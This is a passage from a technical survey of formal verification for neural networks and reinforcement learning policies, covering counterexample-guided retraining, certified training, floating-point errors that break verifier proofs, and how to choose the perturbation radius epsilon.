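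### One step or many

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides guarantees into step-wise and multi-step ones. A step-wise guarantee comes from an ordinary verifier query, which does not include the environment. For a robot with an obstacle directly ahead, the verifier might check whether any sensor reading within ε of the current one could make "forward" the highest-scoring action. A step-wise query that checks whether the robot's original action stays the same is also a local robustness query.

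A multi-step guarantee covers the agent and its environment together, for example that no run from a given set of starting states ever ends in a collision. Proving such a guarantee requires a model of how the environment responds to the agent. Only three entries in the survey's table of tools are multi-step, and two of them rely on functions from control theory used to prove that a system stays safe or stable. If a neural network represents such a function, a verifier has to check that network too.

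Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe over a long run as errors accumulate. This is consistent with the argument for identical runs, where the action doesn't change, so no error can accumulate. Even then, the disturbed run is only as safe as the original, so an agent proved robust that drives into a wall with perfect sensors will also do so with noisy ones.

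Newer methods also relax the step-wise requirement that a region contain no unsafe action. PT-LiRPA, from 2025, instead bounds the probability of an unsafe action within the region by combining linear relaxation with sampling. According to the survey, it does not assume a particular type of noise.

### A parking agent under noise

In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues applied the step-wise approach to an agent that parks a simulated car in 96% of attempts. Its inputs include 61 distance measurements from a laser scanner, and it receives the last five sets of readings at once. It outputs values for throttle, brake, steering and reverse.

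The study took one moment from each of three successful parking manoeuvres and defined two dangerous commands for each. With other cars on both sides of the parking space, for instance, the agent must not accelerate hard to the left, which the study defined as

- throttle at least 0.9
- steering at most −0.75
- brake at most 0.01
- reverse off.

When no noise was added, Marabou found that the agent gave none of the six dangerous commands. These queries appear to fix every input. If so, running the network once at each moment would have given the same answer. The conditions for a dangerous command are also narrow, since a throttle of 0.89 would pass the test above however sharply the car turned.

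Bellotti and colleagues then added noise to the laser readings, which run from −1 to 1, and ran Marabou 1,000 times for each test. They used Gaussian noise, which shifts the readings by random amounts, and pixel noise, which replaces some readings. Low to medium levels of noise usually made dangerous commands more common. In the test above, Gaussian noise led to hard acceleration to the left in 11% of cases, and Marabou ruled it out in the other 89%.

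In most tests the trend reversed as the noise increased. For hard acceleration to the left, the reversal came at a Gaussian noise level of about 0.6 and, with pixel noise, when about 40% of the readings were replaced. The car increasingly stayed still, which counts as safe because no command is classed as dangerous for a stationary car. Under pixel noise, the share of stationary cases levelled off at about 50%.

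Bellotti and colleagues suggest that penalties for collisions during training taught the agent to move only when it was safe. They add that a stationary car could ask the driver to take over. But a car that stays still fails to park. Strong Gaussian noise also pushes many readings outside the range from −1 to 1 that the agent encountered in training, and the agent may have stopped because of how its network happens to respond to such values. If so, it might not stop in other situations.

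The percentages are estimates from random noise, and the study did not verify any epsilon-ball. Verifying one would require a query that lets all 305 laser readings vary within ε and checks whether any combination produces the dangerous command. Bellotti and colleagues leave queries over input ranges and local robustness to future work.

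## Verifier counterexamples inside reinforcement learning

Bellotti and colleagues verified a parking agent after its training had finished, so the dangerous commands they found did not change its behaviour. A feedback loop uses such failures to train the agent further, then verifies it again. With epsilon-balls, the loop works like this:

1. Train the policy for a while.
2. Run it and record some of the states it visits, with a reference action for each.
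3. For each recorded state, check with a verifier whether the policy chooses the reference action throughout the epsilon-ball.
4. Save each counterexample together with the reference action for its ball.
5. Retrain the policy on the saved counterexamples as well as on ordinary experience.
6. Return to step 2. Stop when the verifier proves every ball or when time runs out.

For step 5, a penalty like the one in DL2 is often enough. At each counterexample, it measures how far another action's value exceeds that of the reference action. The trainer can also edit the agent's stored experience. If the agent took the reference action at that step, the trainer can replace the stored observation with the counterexample and keep the reward and next state, because a sensor error does not change the outcome of that action.

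Adversarial training follows the same pattern, with the faster but less thorough PGD in place of the verifier.

Each proof applies only to the exact weights the verifier checked, so retraining invalidates it. Jin, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Trainify*, saw no evidence that alternating ordinary training with verification makes a system more reliable, since changing the weights can affect other properties unpredictably.

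### What a variable epsilon adds

The loop may need a variable radius and a dataset of recorded states. We can test whether the radius needs to vary using four recorded states with critical epsilons of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.15.

| State | Critical epsilon | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| B | 0.04 | robust | fails | fails | fails |
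| C | 0.08 | robust | robust | fails | fails |
| D | 0.15 | robust | robust | robust | fails |

A single verdict for the whole set at ε = 0.1 shows only that the set fails. Separate verdicts for each state show that A, B and C need work. Testing several radii also shows that C falls short by only 0.02 and A by 0.09.

The sweep also suggests which radius to train at next. At 0.05, only A and B fail, and their counterexamples lie within 0.05 of the recorded states. At 0.1, the verifier might return a counterexample for A that is 0.09 away, and correcting it might not fix closer ones. Once A and B pass at 0.05, the trainer can raise the radius, as in certified training.

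Progress can be invisible at a single radius. The table shows two possible results of retraining.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Robust at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 1 of 4 |
| Result 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 1 of 4 |
| Result 2 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |

In result 1, three states improved but the success rate at 0.1 stayed the same. In result 2, the success rate doubled, but the two weakest states became weaker.

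Some radii are also impossible to achieve. If two recorded states are 0.15 apart and have different reference actions, their balls overlap at every radius of 0.075 or more. No policy can satisfy both requirements, so a loop with a fixed ε of 0.1 would never succeed.

Still, the loop can run without a variable epsilon. At a fixed radius of 0.1, it produces three counterexamples to train on. The distance to each one is also an upper limit on a critical epsilon. For example, if the counterexample for A is 0.03 away, A's critical epsilon is at most 0.03.

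### What a dataset adds

The balls are centred on the recorded states, which come with reference actions. Using the same states in every round also allows a fair comparison between policies.

An agent's policy shapes the distribution of states it encounters, as Marzari and colleagues point out in their survey. For example, if a delivery robot used to take the left corridor and takes the right one after retraining, its old recordings cover a corridor it no longer visits. The images and labels for an image classifier, by contrast, do not depend on the network.

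The loop therefore needs both a fixed set of states, to compare rounds, and a fresh set from the current policy. The share of robust states might rise from 60% to 80% on the fixed set but be only 50% on the fresh one. The policy would then be more robust on the fixed states but now visit others where it is less robust.

Reference actions are harder to choose because nobody has labelled the states. The easiest choice is the policy's own action at the centre of the ball, but if that action is wrong, the loop will train the agent to repeat it throughout the ball.

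Sometimes a better source exists, such as the lookup table behind ACAS Xu or the PID controller that the drone's network imitated. A search can also find good actions. In a 2017 report for the company Galois, Zhu and Magill looked for states close to an expert's run in which the policy acted very differently from the expert. They then used tree search, which tries sequences of actions, to test and improve the policy from those states. They report that this approach reduced the data needed for training by several orders of magnitude in a case study on Pong.

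Even with perfect reference actions, the loop should not aim for 100% robustness at a fixed radius, because any useful policy has to change its action somewhere. If a car should brake once an obstacle is within 10 metres, a recorded state at 10.1 metres has a critical epsilon of at most 0.1 metres. Retraining the policy to pass at a larger radius around that state would move the braking point to the wrong place.

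### Cells instead of balls

Trainify, a system by Jin and colleagues, divides the state space into boxes called cells instead of using epsilon-balls or recorded states. It gives the network the limits of a cell rather than the exact state, so the network chooses the same action everywhere in the cell. In one task, a car in a valley has to reach a hilltop, and a cell might contain every position from 0 to 0.2 and every velocity from 0 to 0.02.

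For each cell, Trainify uses the equations of motion to compute a box that contains every possible next state. Every cell that this box touches counts as a possible successor, which gives a finite map of moves between cells. A model checker, a program that examines such maps exhaustively, can then test whether the car always reaches the hilltop. If the test passes, the guarantee covers whole runs, unlike the one-step checks in the loop above.

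If the check fails, Trainify splits the cells where it failed and resumes training. The cell above could become two, with positions from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 0.2. The policy can then have a different action for each half. Some failures are spurious because the boxes also contain states that the system can't reach. Trainify splits those cells anyway, which adds extra rounds.

Jin and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network and property on six control tasks. Trainify produced a verified agent in all 16 cases. The verifier Verisig 2.0 proved the property for conventionally trained agents in eight cases. It did not support the property in six of the other eight, so this comparison exaggerates the difference. However, simulations of the conventional agents found real violations in three of the eight unproved cases. Both kinds of agent earned about the same rewards.

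A perturbation that keeps the state within its cell can't change the action. But a state at the edge of a cell can have a critical epsilon close to zero, because a tiny perturbation may move it into a neighbouring cell with a different action. The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Ten intervals per input give 100 cells for two inputs and a million for six, so the method best suits systems with few inputs.

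### Counterexamples as examples to learn from

Researchers at Bar-Ilan University used formal verification to help train policies in a series of papers. *Learning Through Imitation by Using Formal Verification* (Raviv, Bronshtein and colleagues) proposed using it as an expert that finds weaknesses in a policy during training. *Prediction and Control of Stochastic Agents Using Formal Methods* (Raviv and Kugler, 2023) extended the idea to environments with random outcomes.

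They tested the method on Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes. The agent stores its estimated returns in a table rather than a neural network. After a set number of training rounds, a model checker tests whether always taking the best action in the table leads to the goal from every starting position. If not, it produces a failing run, which the agent uses as an "expert trajectory". Training stops after a fixed number of rounds or once the probability of reaching the goal is high enough.

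Without this feedback, the agents almost never reached the goal on 10-by-10 and 20-by-20 grids. With it, their success rates rose substantially, especially when the environment was less random. The paper does not explain how a failing run becomes an example to follow. One solution would be to have the model checker try to prove that the goal is unreachable, since any counterexample would be a route to the goal.

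In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Formal Verification*, Raviv, Vistuch and colleagues (2026) used counterexamples as corrective feedback for neural networks learning Frozen Lake and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They report higher success rates and up to 70% fewer training episodes. The 70% figure is the largest saving, and episode counts leave out the time spent on verification. Both games have a finite number of positions, so they do not test how well the method would work with continuous sensor readings.

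*Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) describes a system that first changes the reward to discourage violations. If the agent rarely or never violates a property during training but the verifier still refutes it, the system also adds generated counterexamples to the agent's stored experience. A verifier is most useful for finding such violations, because the agent would hardly ever encounter them by itself.

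### Restarting near failures

An agent can also start training episodes near its past failures. In *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, Marzari, Donti and colleagues (2025) draw a box around the state just before each violation, such as a collision. The next episode starts inside one of these boxes with probability ε, and otherwise at a random state. Here ε is a probability rather than a radius, and it decreases during training.

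The boxes resemble epsilon-balls of a fixed size. In the paper's navigation example, each input ranges over an interval of width 0.05, or an L-infinity radius of 0.025. If two boxes are similar enough, the method merges them into one that covers both.

This design assumes that states close to a failure are also risky. Marzari, Donti and colleagues acknowledge that this is not always true. In a power grid, a small change can have a very different effect, so they use the exact state instead of a box. The method also requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state.

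Violations in simulation create the boxes, and the verifier is used only after training. Marzari, Donti and colleagues used it to measure the share of each of three boxes in which a robot would collide. Across four training algorithms and three boxes, adding restarts lowered the collision share in 10 of 12 comparisons. For PPO, a common algorithm, it fell from 0.59% to 0.22% in the worst box. But the three boxes came from the training of the agents that used restarts, which may have favoured those agents.

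During training, restarts cut the share of steps in which a version of PPO with safety constraints violated a speed limit from 57% to 4% on a simulated hopping robot. But on the power grid, the share of steps with violations rose from 44% to 59% because the agent spent more time in unstable conditions.

### Bounds as a graded signal

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) uses epsilon-balls but no counterexamples. Its system, CAROL, learns a model of the environment and computes bounds on the agent's total reward over several steps. At each step, the observation can be anywhere in an L-infinity ball around the true state.

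One of their examples, without its random noise, starts in state 1. The action equals the observation, the next state is the state plus the action, and the reward is also the state plus the action. Without a disturbance, two steps earn 2 + 4 = 6. With ε = 0.5:

- The first observation lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the first reward is between 1.5 and 2.5.
- The next state also lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and the agent observes something between 1 and 3. The second reward is between 2.5 and 5.5.
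- The total is between 4 and 8.

The gap between the normal reward and the guaranteed one is 6 − 4 = 2. CAROL adds a penalty when this gap exceeds a permitted limit. If the action were half the observation, the normal reward would be 3.75 and the guaranteed one 2.875, so the gap would shrink to 0.875. Small changes in the policy change the gap slightly, so training gets a graded signal even though ε stays at 0.5. Reducing the gap alone is risky, since in this example the less sensitive policy lowers both rewards.

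CAROL gradually raises ε during training, to between 0.05 and 0.075 on four simulated robots. Because the bounds loosen at every step, Yang and colleagues certified the trained policies at ε = 1/255, a radius 13 to 19 times smaller. Even then, they could not obtain a good guarantee for the robot Ant over 10 steps or for HalfCheetah over 20 steps.

The certificates also depend on the learned model. The guarantee includes a correction of (1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ) · C, where δ is the probability that the model's error exceeds its stated limit, T is the number of steps and C is a constant. Yang and colleagues used δ = 0.1, which makes the correction 10% of C for one step and 65% for ten.

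Under attack at the training radius, CAROL's average score on Ant fell only from 5,697 to 5,362, while the score of the method it is based on fell from 4,052 to 406. On Walker2d, a method that limits changes in the policy at each step did better than CAROL, with and without an attack.

### A global property of highway driving

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, checked a network that drives a car behind another on a highway. The network chooses whether to brake, idle or accelerate. The property they checked defines safe actions by the laws of motion, so it needs no recorded states or reference actions.

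Suppose both cars are 5 metres long and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The rear car, at 20 metres per second, needs 20²/(2 · 5) = 40 metres to stop, and the front car, at 10 metres per second, needs 10 metres. To avoid a collision, the distance between their positions must be more than 40 − 10 + 5 = 35 metres. If the rear car idles for a second before braking, it travels another 20 metres, so the distance must be more than 55 metres. At 45 metres, the network must therefore brake immediately, regardless of what it did in training.

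Prebet and colleagues proved that a car never hits the car in front if it always satisfies this kind of condition. A verifier then searched for every input region in which their network violated the condition, and found 14,917 in 3.6 hours. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in the standard environment and 3,593 when the front car braked hard.

The counterexamples pointed to a fault in the simulator. Front cars almost never braked hard during training, so the network had not learned to leave enough room. Prebet and colleagues changed the simulator so that other cars often made emergency stops and most episodes began in states where a crash could still be avoided. They then trained a second, smaller network. This network never crashed in 1,000 test runs with a braking front car, but the verifier still found 11,059 counterexample regions in 1.9 hours.

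The drop from 14,917 to 11,059 regions does not measure progress, because the second network was smaller and its specification covered up to five cars instead of two. The regions also differ in size, so fewer regions could still cover more states. Simulations from the second network's regions produced more crashes, 4,852 in the standard environment and 8,713 with a braking front car. A few of these crashes were artefacts of the simulator's coarse time steps.

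This was one round of the loop, in which the researchers used the counterexamples to decide what to change in the simulator instead of feeding them directly into training. They also tested the first network with a shield that replaces an unsafe action with the network's highest-ranked safe one. When the car in front braked, the network crashed in 99.6% of runs without the shield and in none with it.

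### Whether the loop needs epsilon and a dataset

The table compares the systems by what they check and how they respond to a failure.

| System | Region checked | Source of the region | What a failure changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainify | cells | a grid over the whole state space | the size of the cells |
| Raviv and Kugler's Frozen Lake agent | whole runs | every starting position on a finite grid | the example runs |
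| ε-retrain | boxes of fixed size | states just before a violation | where episodes start |
| CAROL | epsilon-balls | states from the current policy's simulated runs | the training loss |
| Highway study | one global region | equations of motion | the simulator, by hand |

None of them repeatedly verifies balls of varying radius around a fixed dataset, so the loop does not require this. A global property is often better when someone can write it down, since it also covers states the agent has not yet visited. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) extends this approach by training a controller together with a certificate, a function that proves the controller safe if it meets certain conditions. Marabou searches for states that violate those conditions, and the counterexamples become new training data.

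For an agent that plays Pong from the screen, nobody can write a formula that separates realistic images from random pixels, so recorded observations are the most practical way to specify which inputs matter. They also help when the correct action is too complicated to express as a rule but a person or a slower program can supply it for individual states.

Instead of varying epsilon, one can also get a graded signal at a single radius from bounds or from the share of a region in which the policy fails, which Marzari, Donti and colleagues measured. But a bound can improve because the network has become easier to analyse rather than more robust, and the share of failing states can be tiny even when a failure lies very close to the centre. A critical epsilon avoids both problems, but finding it takes several verifier queries.

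### The cost of a round

Suppose the loop checks 1,000 states, the agent has four actions and each query takes a second. Checking one radius takes up to 3,000 queries, or 50 minutes. Eight steps of binary search per state take up to 24,000 queries, or 6.7 hours. Over 50 rounds, checking one radius takes less than two days, while binary search takes up to two weeks.

Verification can take far longer than training. For Trainify's pole-balancing agent, an average iteration took 135 seconds of training and 3,266 seconds of verification. Prebet and colleagues made their second network smaller partly because verification time grows exponentially with network size.

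The loop can reduce computation by testing the policy on old counterexamples before it calls the verifier, since each test takes only one pass through the network. It can also run PGD before the verifier, and sweep over several radii only every tenth round. However, the conflicts that Elsaleh and colleagues reuse between queries are valid only for one set of weights, so they can't simply carry over to a retrained policy.

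### Overfitting to the recorded states

A network can learn the correct action at a counterexample and still choose a wrong one nearby, so *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* adds several points sampled around each counterexample to the training data.

The same problem can affect whole balls. If the loop trains on failures from the same 1,000 states in every round, the policy may become robust only around those states. Running the verifier on a separate set of states, never used for retraining, can show whether this has happened. The two sets should come from different runs, because consecutive states in a run are often almost identical. Bosman and colleagues found similar robustness on training and test images, but their networks had not been trained on counterexamples from particular balls.

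### Whether the loop ends

*Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) analyses a general form of the loop. It defines a counterexample as a starting state from which the agent later reaches an unsafe state. The algorithm alternates between finding counterexamples and changing the policy to remove them. It is not guaranteed to end, but if it does and the verifier is complete, the final policy is safe.

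Suppose, for example, that an agent should brake throughout the ball from 0 to 0.2, but it fails to brake at inputs up to 0.08. The verifier returns 0.04 as a counterexample, and retraining corrects the policy only at that point and above. The next counterexamples are 0.02, 0.01, and so on. After ten rounds the agent still fails below about 0.00008, so the loop continues. If each correction instead extends 0.01 below the counterexample, as it can when training includes nearby points, the loop ends after three rounds.

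The policy can also oscillate, with each correction undoing the previous one. Boetius and Leue therefore keep all earlier counterexamples. This prevents the policy from returning to an old mistake, but it doesn't prevent new ones.

They also propose training without reference actions. A second network, called a safety critic, predicts the worst safety level along the rest of a run. For a robot that must stay at least 1 metre from obstacles, the safety level could be its distance minus 1. If the distances along a run are 5, 3 and 0.5 metres, the worst level is −0.5, and the starting state is a counterexample. Training changes the policy until the critic predicts at least 0 for that state.

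The critic can be wrong, so the algorithm retrains it on each counterexample it fails to recognise. This retraining could also go on forever if the critic forgets earlier counterexamples, so Boetius and Leue propose keeping past unsafe runs. They had not yet tested the method experimentally.

In practice, the loop needs a limit on the number of rounds. The last round may make the policy worse, so it makes sense to keep the policy from the round that did best on the separate set of states. That policy then needs one more run to record the states it visits, and verification at those states, since they may differ from the ones used to train it.

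## Verified results that mislead

Certified accuracy and retraining loops both depend on the verifier's answers, and a proof can mislead in two ways. It may hold for the network as a mathematical function but not for the program that implements it. It may also hold for the program but establish the wrong property, such as that the network gives the same label to an image of a 3 and to an altered version that people read as a 5.

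### Rounding in the deployed network

Computers store a network's values as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, the next number after 2²⁴ (16,777,216) is 16,777,218, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back down to 2²⁴. As a result, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. The order also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 equals 1 in both.

Each neuron adds up many terms, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs processed at once. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, note that the order can also vary unpredictably when a computer runs many additions in parallel. Because of rounding, the same weights can therefore produce slightly different functions on different machines, while verifiers usually analyse the function computed in exact real arithmetic.

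### Breaking proofs with tiny changes

The differences are usually tiny, so they matter most where the margin is close to zero. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such places in small convolutional networks trained against PGD. They used the complete verifier MIPVerify, with ε = 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10:

1. Take an image at which MIPVerify proves robustness and dim it until any further dimming would make the proof fail.
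2. Use the verifier to find the image in the ball with the smallest margin.
3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel and keep those that reduce the margin, until the running network gives a wrong label.

The tests covered 32 images from each of two datasets and five ways of computing convolutions, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of these, the tests found a mislabelled input inside a ball that MIPVerify had declared robust. The convolution method with the largest rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

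Jia and Rinard used ordinary networks but chose images at the limit of robustness. Rounding is much less likely to change the label of a typical test image with a comfortable margin.

CROWN's loose bounds offered some protection. Because they need a larger margin, CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the dimmed ones. This protection disappears if an attacker also designs the network. Jia and Rinard built a network whose two scores differed by only 0.0000001. CROWN proved it robust, but they found wrong labels with all five convolution methods.

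### Networks that behave differently when deployed

An attacker who supplies the network can do far more damage. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network that triggers numerical errors in the verifier's optimisation software. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifier set-ups on this network, and three failed.

Szász and colleagues then designed attacks that would work even if the verifier's arithmetic were exact. They gave an MNIST classifier an extra neuron that computes a sum such as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ and acts as a hidden switch. One of their networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit.

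Other switches depend on the order of addition. The hardest one to detect adds 512 ones, then adds a very large number and subtracts it. Adding from left to right gives 512. If the large number comes first, rounding removes every 1 and the result is 0. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic would always calculate 512 and miss the other behaviour.

The table shows how many of ten verifier set-ups detected each switch. For order switches, it also shows how often the switch changed the network's labels, out of eight combinations of software, hardware and batch size.

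| What activates the switch | Detected by | Changed the labels in |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0 of 10 | one of the two precisions, by design |
| Order, easy to detect | 10 of 10 | 5 of 8 |
| Order, harder | 4 of 10 | 1 of 8 |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 10 | 0 of 8 |

With the easiest order switch, increasing the batch size from 1 to 10 on the same graphics processor and software raised accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%. The hardest switch never changed the labels in practice, so missing it is a more theoretical failure. The precision switch is a realistic threat because nine of the ten set-ups ran in 64-bit arithmetic, while many networks run in 32-bit. These experiments concern networks from an untrusted source and do not show that ordinary training produces such switches.

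### Planted counterexamples

Programming errors can also produce false proofs. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen et al., 2024) is designed to expose these errors, using networks trained to have counterexamples at known positions.

For each chosen image, Zhou and colleagues picked a random point near the edge of the epsilon-ball and a wrong label for it. They trained the network to give that label at the point by a small margin, but to give the correct label at the points PGD found. Training on new PGD points tended to undo what the network had learned from earlier ones, so they also reused the points from the previous 300 epochs. They then ran much stronger attacks and kept only the counterexamples that those attacks failed to find, which left 206 in 26 small networks.

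The benchmark exposed false proofs by three verifiers. Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave false proofs on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of an image with its average. Both verifiers used a software library that wrongly treated the distance between patches as always equal to their width. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 29 of 30 instances on three other networks. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in the connection to an external solver, but the cause is unknown.

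Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. In the 2026 competition, SuperSimple used the same library as alpha-beta-CROWN.

In 2025, every property in the competition's version of the benchmark was false, so a verifier could have avoided mistakes by never reporting a proof. In the 2026 version, five verifiers each proved 14 of the 60 properties. NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect results on that version, and alpha-beta-CROWN gave one.

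### When a counterexample counts

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. Suppose a verifier submits an altered image of a 7 for which the network scores "7" at 3.20000 and "9" at 3.19996. The image is not a counterexample because "7" still scores slightly higher, but the verifier's arithmetic may have rounded differently and put "9" ahead.

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that fell slightly outside the specification's bounds. A network that is robust within 0.03 may have a counterexample at a distance of 0.0300001. One verifier could then prove the property while another reported that counterexample, and the judges might have to accept both answers.

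Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026. The organisers run each submitted input through a fixed version of the same software on a CPU, then classify the result:

| Input | Output in the organisers' run | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| exactly within the specified region | violates the property | full points, and refutes any proof by another verifier |
| exactly within the specified region | violates it only if the judges allow a tolerance of 0.0001 | full points, but refutes no proof |
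| outside the region | any | 150-point penalty |
| exactly within the specified region | does not violate it even with the tolerance | 150-point penalty |

The altered 7 falls in the second row, because its scores differ by only 0.00004. A verifier that proved robustness for the same ball would also get full points, even though the two answers contradict each other.

Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise that avoids penalising small numerical differences without letting a near miss overturn a valid proof. But the organisers' own run also involves rounding, so its output can differ from that of the real-number network that many verifiers analyse. Fixing the software version makes the verdict reproducible, but a different version might still judge a borderline case differently.

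Agate, which had a late bug, gave 955 of the 1,135 incorrect results in the main track. The other 12 verifiers gave the remaining 180, about 0.7% of their answers. The total includes invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. It may omit some false proofs, because the organisers generally detect one only when another verifier finds a valid counterexample.

### Digits that change within the ball

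A correctly verified result can still mislead if the ball contains images that deserve different labels. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. At that radius, a black pixel (0) can brighten to 0.4 and a white pixel (1) can darken to 0.6, which removes most of the contrast. At ε = 0.5, every ball contains the same uniformly grey image, so no network can correctly classify every image in the balls around two different digits.

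Tramèr and colleagues tried to alter 100 test images so that people would see a different digit. Their automated method slightly rotated and shifted images of other digits, then used the one closest to the original as a guide. They also altered images by hand. They counted an attempt as successful if at least 70% of the people who labelled the result agreed on a new digit.

| Radius | Automated changes that succeeded | Changes by hand that succeeded |
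|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues tested a digit classifier certified at an epsilon of 0.4 on images altered within that bound. It agreed with people on 60% of the images altered automatically, but on only 12% of those altered by hand. The proofs were correct, but they guaranteed that the network would keep the original label even when the image had become a different digit. The researchers call this fault excessive invariance.

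A radius of 0.3 is standard for MNIST, and the best networks have a certified accuracy of about 94% at this radius. If the correct label can change within it for 26% of test digits, at least 20% of all test digits must have a label that can change and also be certified. For those digits, the certificate guarantees a wrong answer on some image in the ball.

Each image has a smallest change that turns it into another class. A network that is robust beyond that distance gives the original and changed images the same label, so it must get one of them wrong. A smaller radius leaves out larger changes that don't affect the meaning, such as shifting a digit slightly. No single radius avoids both problems for every image. A better measure of distance could in principle, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task. This is because, if images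 of the same class were always closer to each other than to any other image, a program could label a new image by finding its nearest labelled example.

The study uses MNIST because it was the only image dataset for which researchers could train networks to be robust at large radii. The usual radii for CIFAR-10 are at most 8/255, or about 0.03, so the class is much less likely to change within the ball.

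### Violations that people would accept

The opposite mistake is a false violation, in which the network changes its label to another reasonable one. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues used alpha-beta-CROWN to find counterexamples for three MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks. One counterexample started from an untidy 0 that also looked like a 6. Labelling the altered image "6" violates robustness, but a person might do the same.

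People could not inspect thousands of images, so Afzal and colleagues used other classifiers to judge the labels. A label counted as reasonable if at least three of nine classifiers chose it for MNIST, or at least four of 13 for CIFAR-10. They report that 6.9% of MNIST counterexamples and 1.95% of CIFAR-10 counterexamples were false violations, but these percentages match only the first network and radius listed for each dataset. Their full counts give 5.7% for MNIST (190 of 3,320) and 3.4% for CIFAR-10 (75 of 2,231).

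They then checked the results for the first MNIST network at ε = 0.03 by hand:

| | People: false violation | People: real violation |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers: false violation | 35 | 13 |
| Classifiers: real violation | 44 | 603 |

People judged 79 of the 695 counterexamples to be false violations, or 11.4% (the paper gives 12.86%). The classifiers had missed 44 of these 79, including 27 of the 35 for the first CIFAR-10 network, so a panel of classifiers is a poor substitute for people in identifying false violations.

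Afzal and colleagues also relaxed the property to let the network give an altered image any label that the panel considered reasonable for the original. Across the three MNIST networks and two radii, the number of proofs rose from 1,572 to 1,682. Relaxing the property helps when the original is ambiguous, but it would not solve the problem at ε = 0.4, where even a clear digit can turn into another one.

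### Choosing epsilon

The right radius depends on what the proof is for. If the proof is meant to cover sensor noise, the radius should come from the sensor's measured error, converted to the scale of the network's inputs. For example, a distance sensor with a range of 10 metres and a maximum error of 2 centimetres gives ε = 0.002 if the inputs run from 0 to 1.

Random noise often has no maximum, so the radius can cover only a share of cases. For a given radius, this share falls quickly as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a laser scanner takes 61 readings, each with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. A radius of 2σ covers 95% of individual readings but only 6% of complete scans. Covering 99% of scans takes a radius of about 3.8σ.

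When the threat is an attacker, the radius should reflect what the attacker can change. Someone who edits an image file can change every pixel by any amount, so a small ε covers only attacks that aim to go unnoticed. A sticker on a traffic sign changes a few pixels by a lot, so a small L-infinity ball does not include that attack.

Many studies take their radii from earlier work. Afzal and colleagues, for example, used 0.03 and 0.05 from the verification competition. Reusing radii makes results comparable, but it does not show whether the proof covers the noise or attacks that a particular system will face. The output tolerance needs to be chosen with the same care, as the near-trivial settings in the drone study show.

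Whatever the purpose, the radius should be smaller than the distance at which the correct answer changes. A simple check is to have people label some heavily altered images from the ball before running the verifier. If their labels differ from the original image's label, the property is wrong for that image, and either a proof or a counterexample would be of little use.

### Remedies for numerical errors

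A verifier can remain sound despite rounding errors if it rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the exact result always lies between them. PyRAT's developers describe their verifier as sound for floating-point arithmetic on a CPU, but this claim does not cover the graphics processors that the fastest verifiers use. Szász and colleagues also prove that such bounds can miss the deployed network's output if the network adds numbers in a different order from the verifier. They suggest fixing the order in the deployed program and having the verifier follow it exactly, with the same precision and rounding, but they did not build such a verifier.

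A simpler idea is to verify a slightly larger ball than the one claimed, for example by proving robustness at a radius of 0.1 and claiming it only at 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, because an attacker can design the network to magnify floating-point errors.

They also suggest quantised networks, which use only multiples of a fixed step. If every correct result is a multiple of 0.01 and no error exceeds 0.004, then when the computed value is 0.373, the correct result must be 0.37. Rounding to the nearest multiple therefore removes the error. Binarised networks are the extreme case, but they can be hard to verify, as the competition's traffic-sign networks show.

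The number types in VNN-LIB 2.0 make the question clearer, but the verifier still has to resolve it. ONNX also still lacks a formal semantics. Roy and colleagues report that a working group formed in 2024 to define the meaning of part of the format but had announced no release date by 2026.

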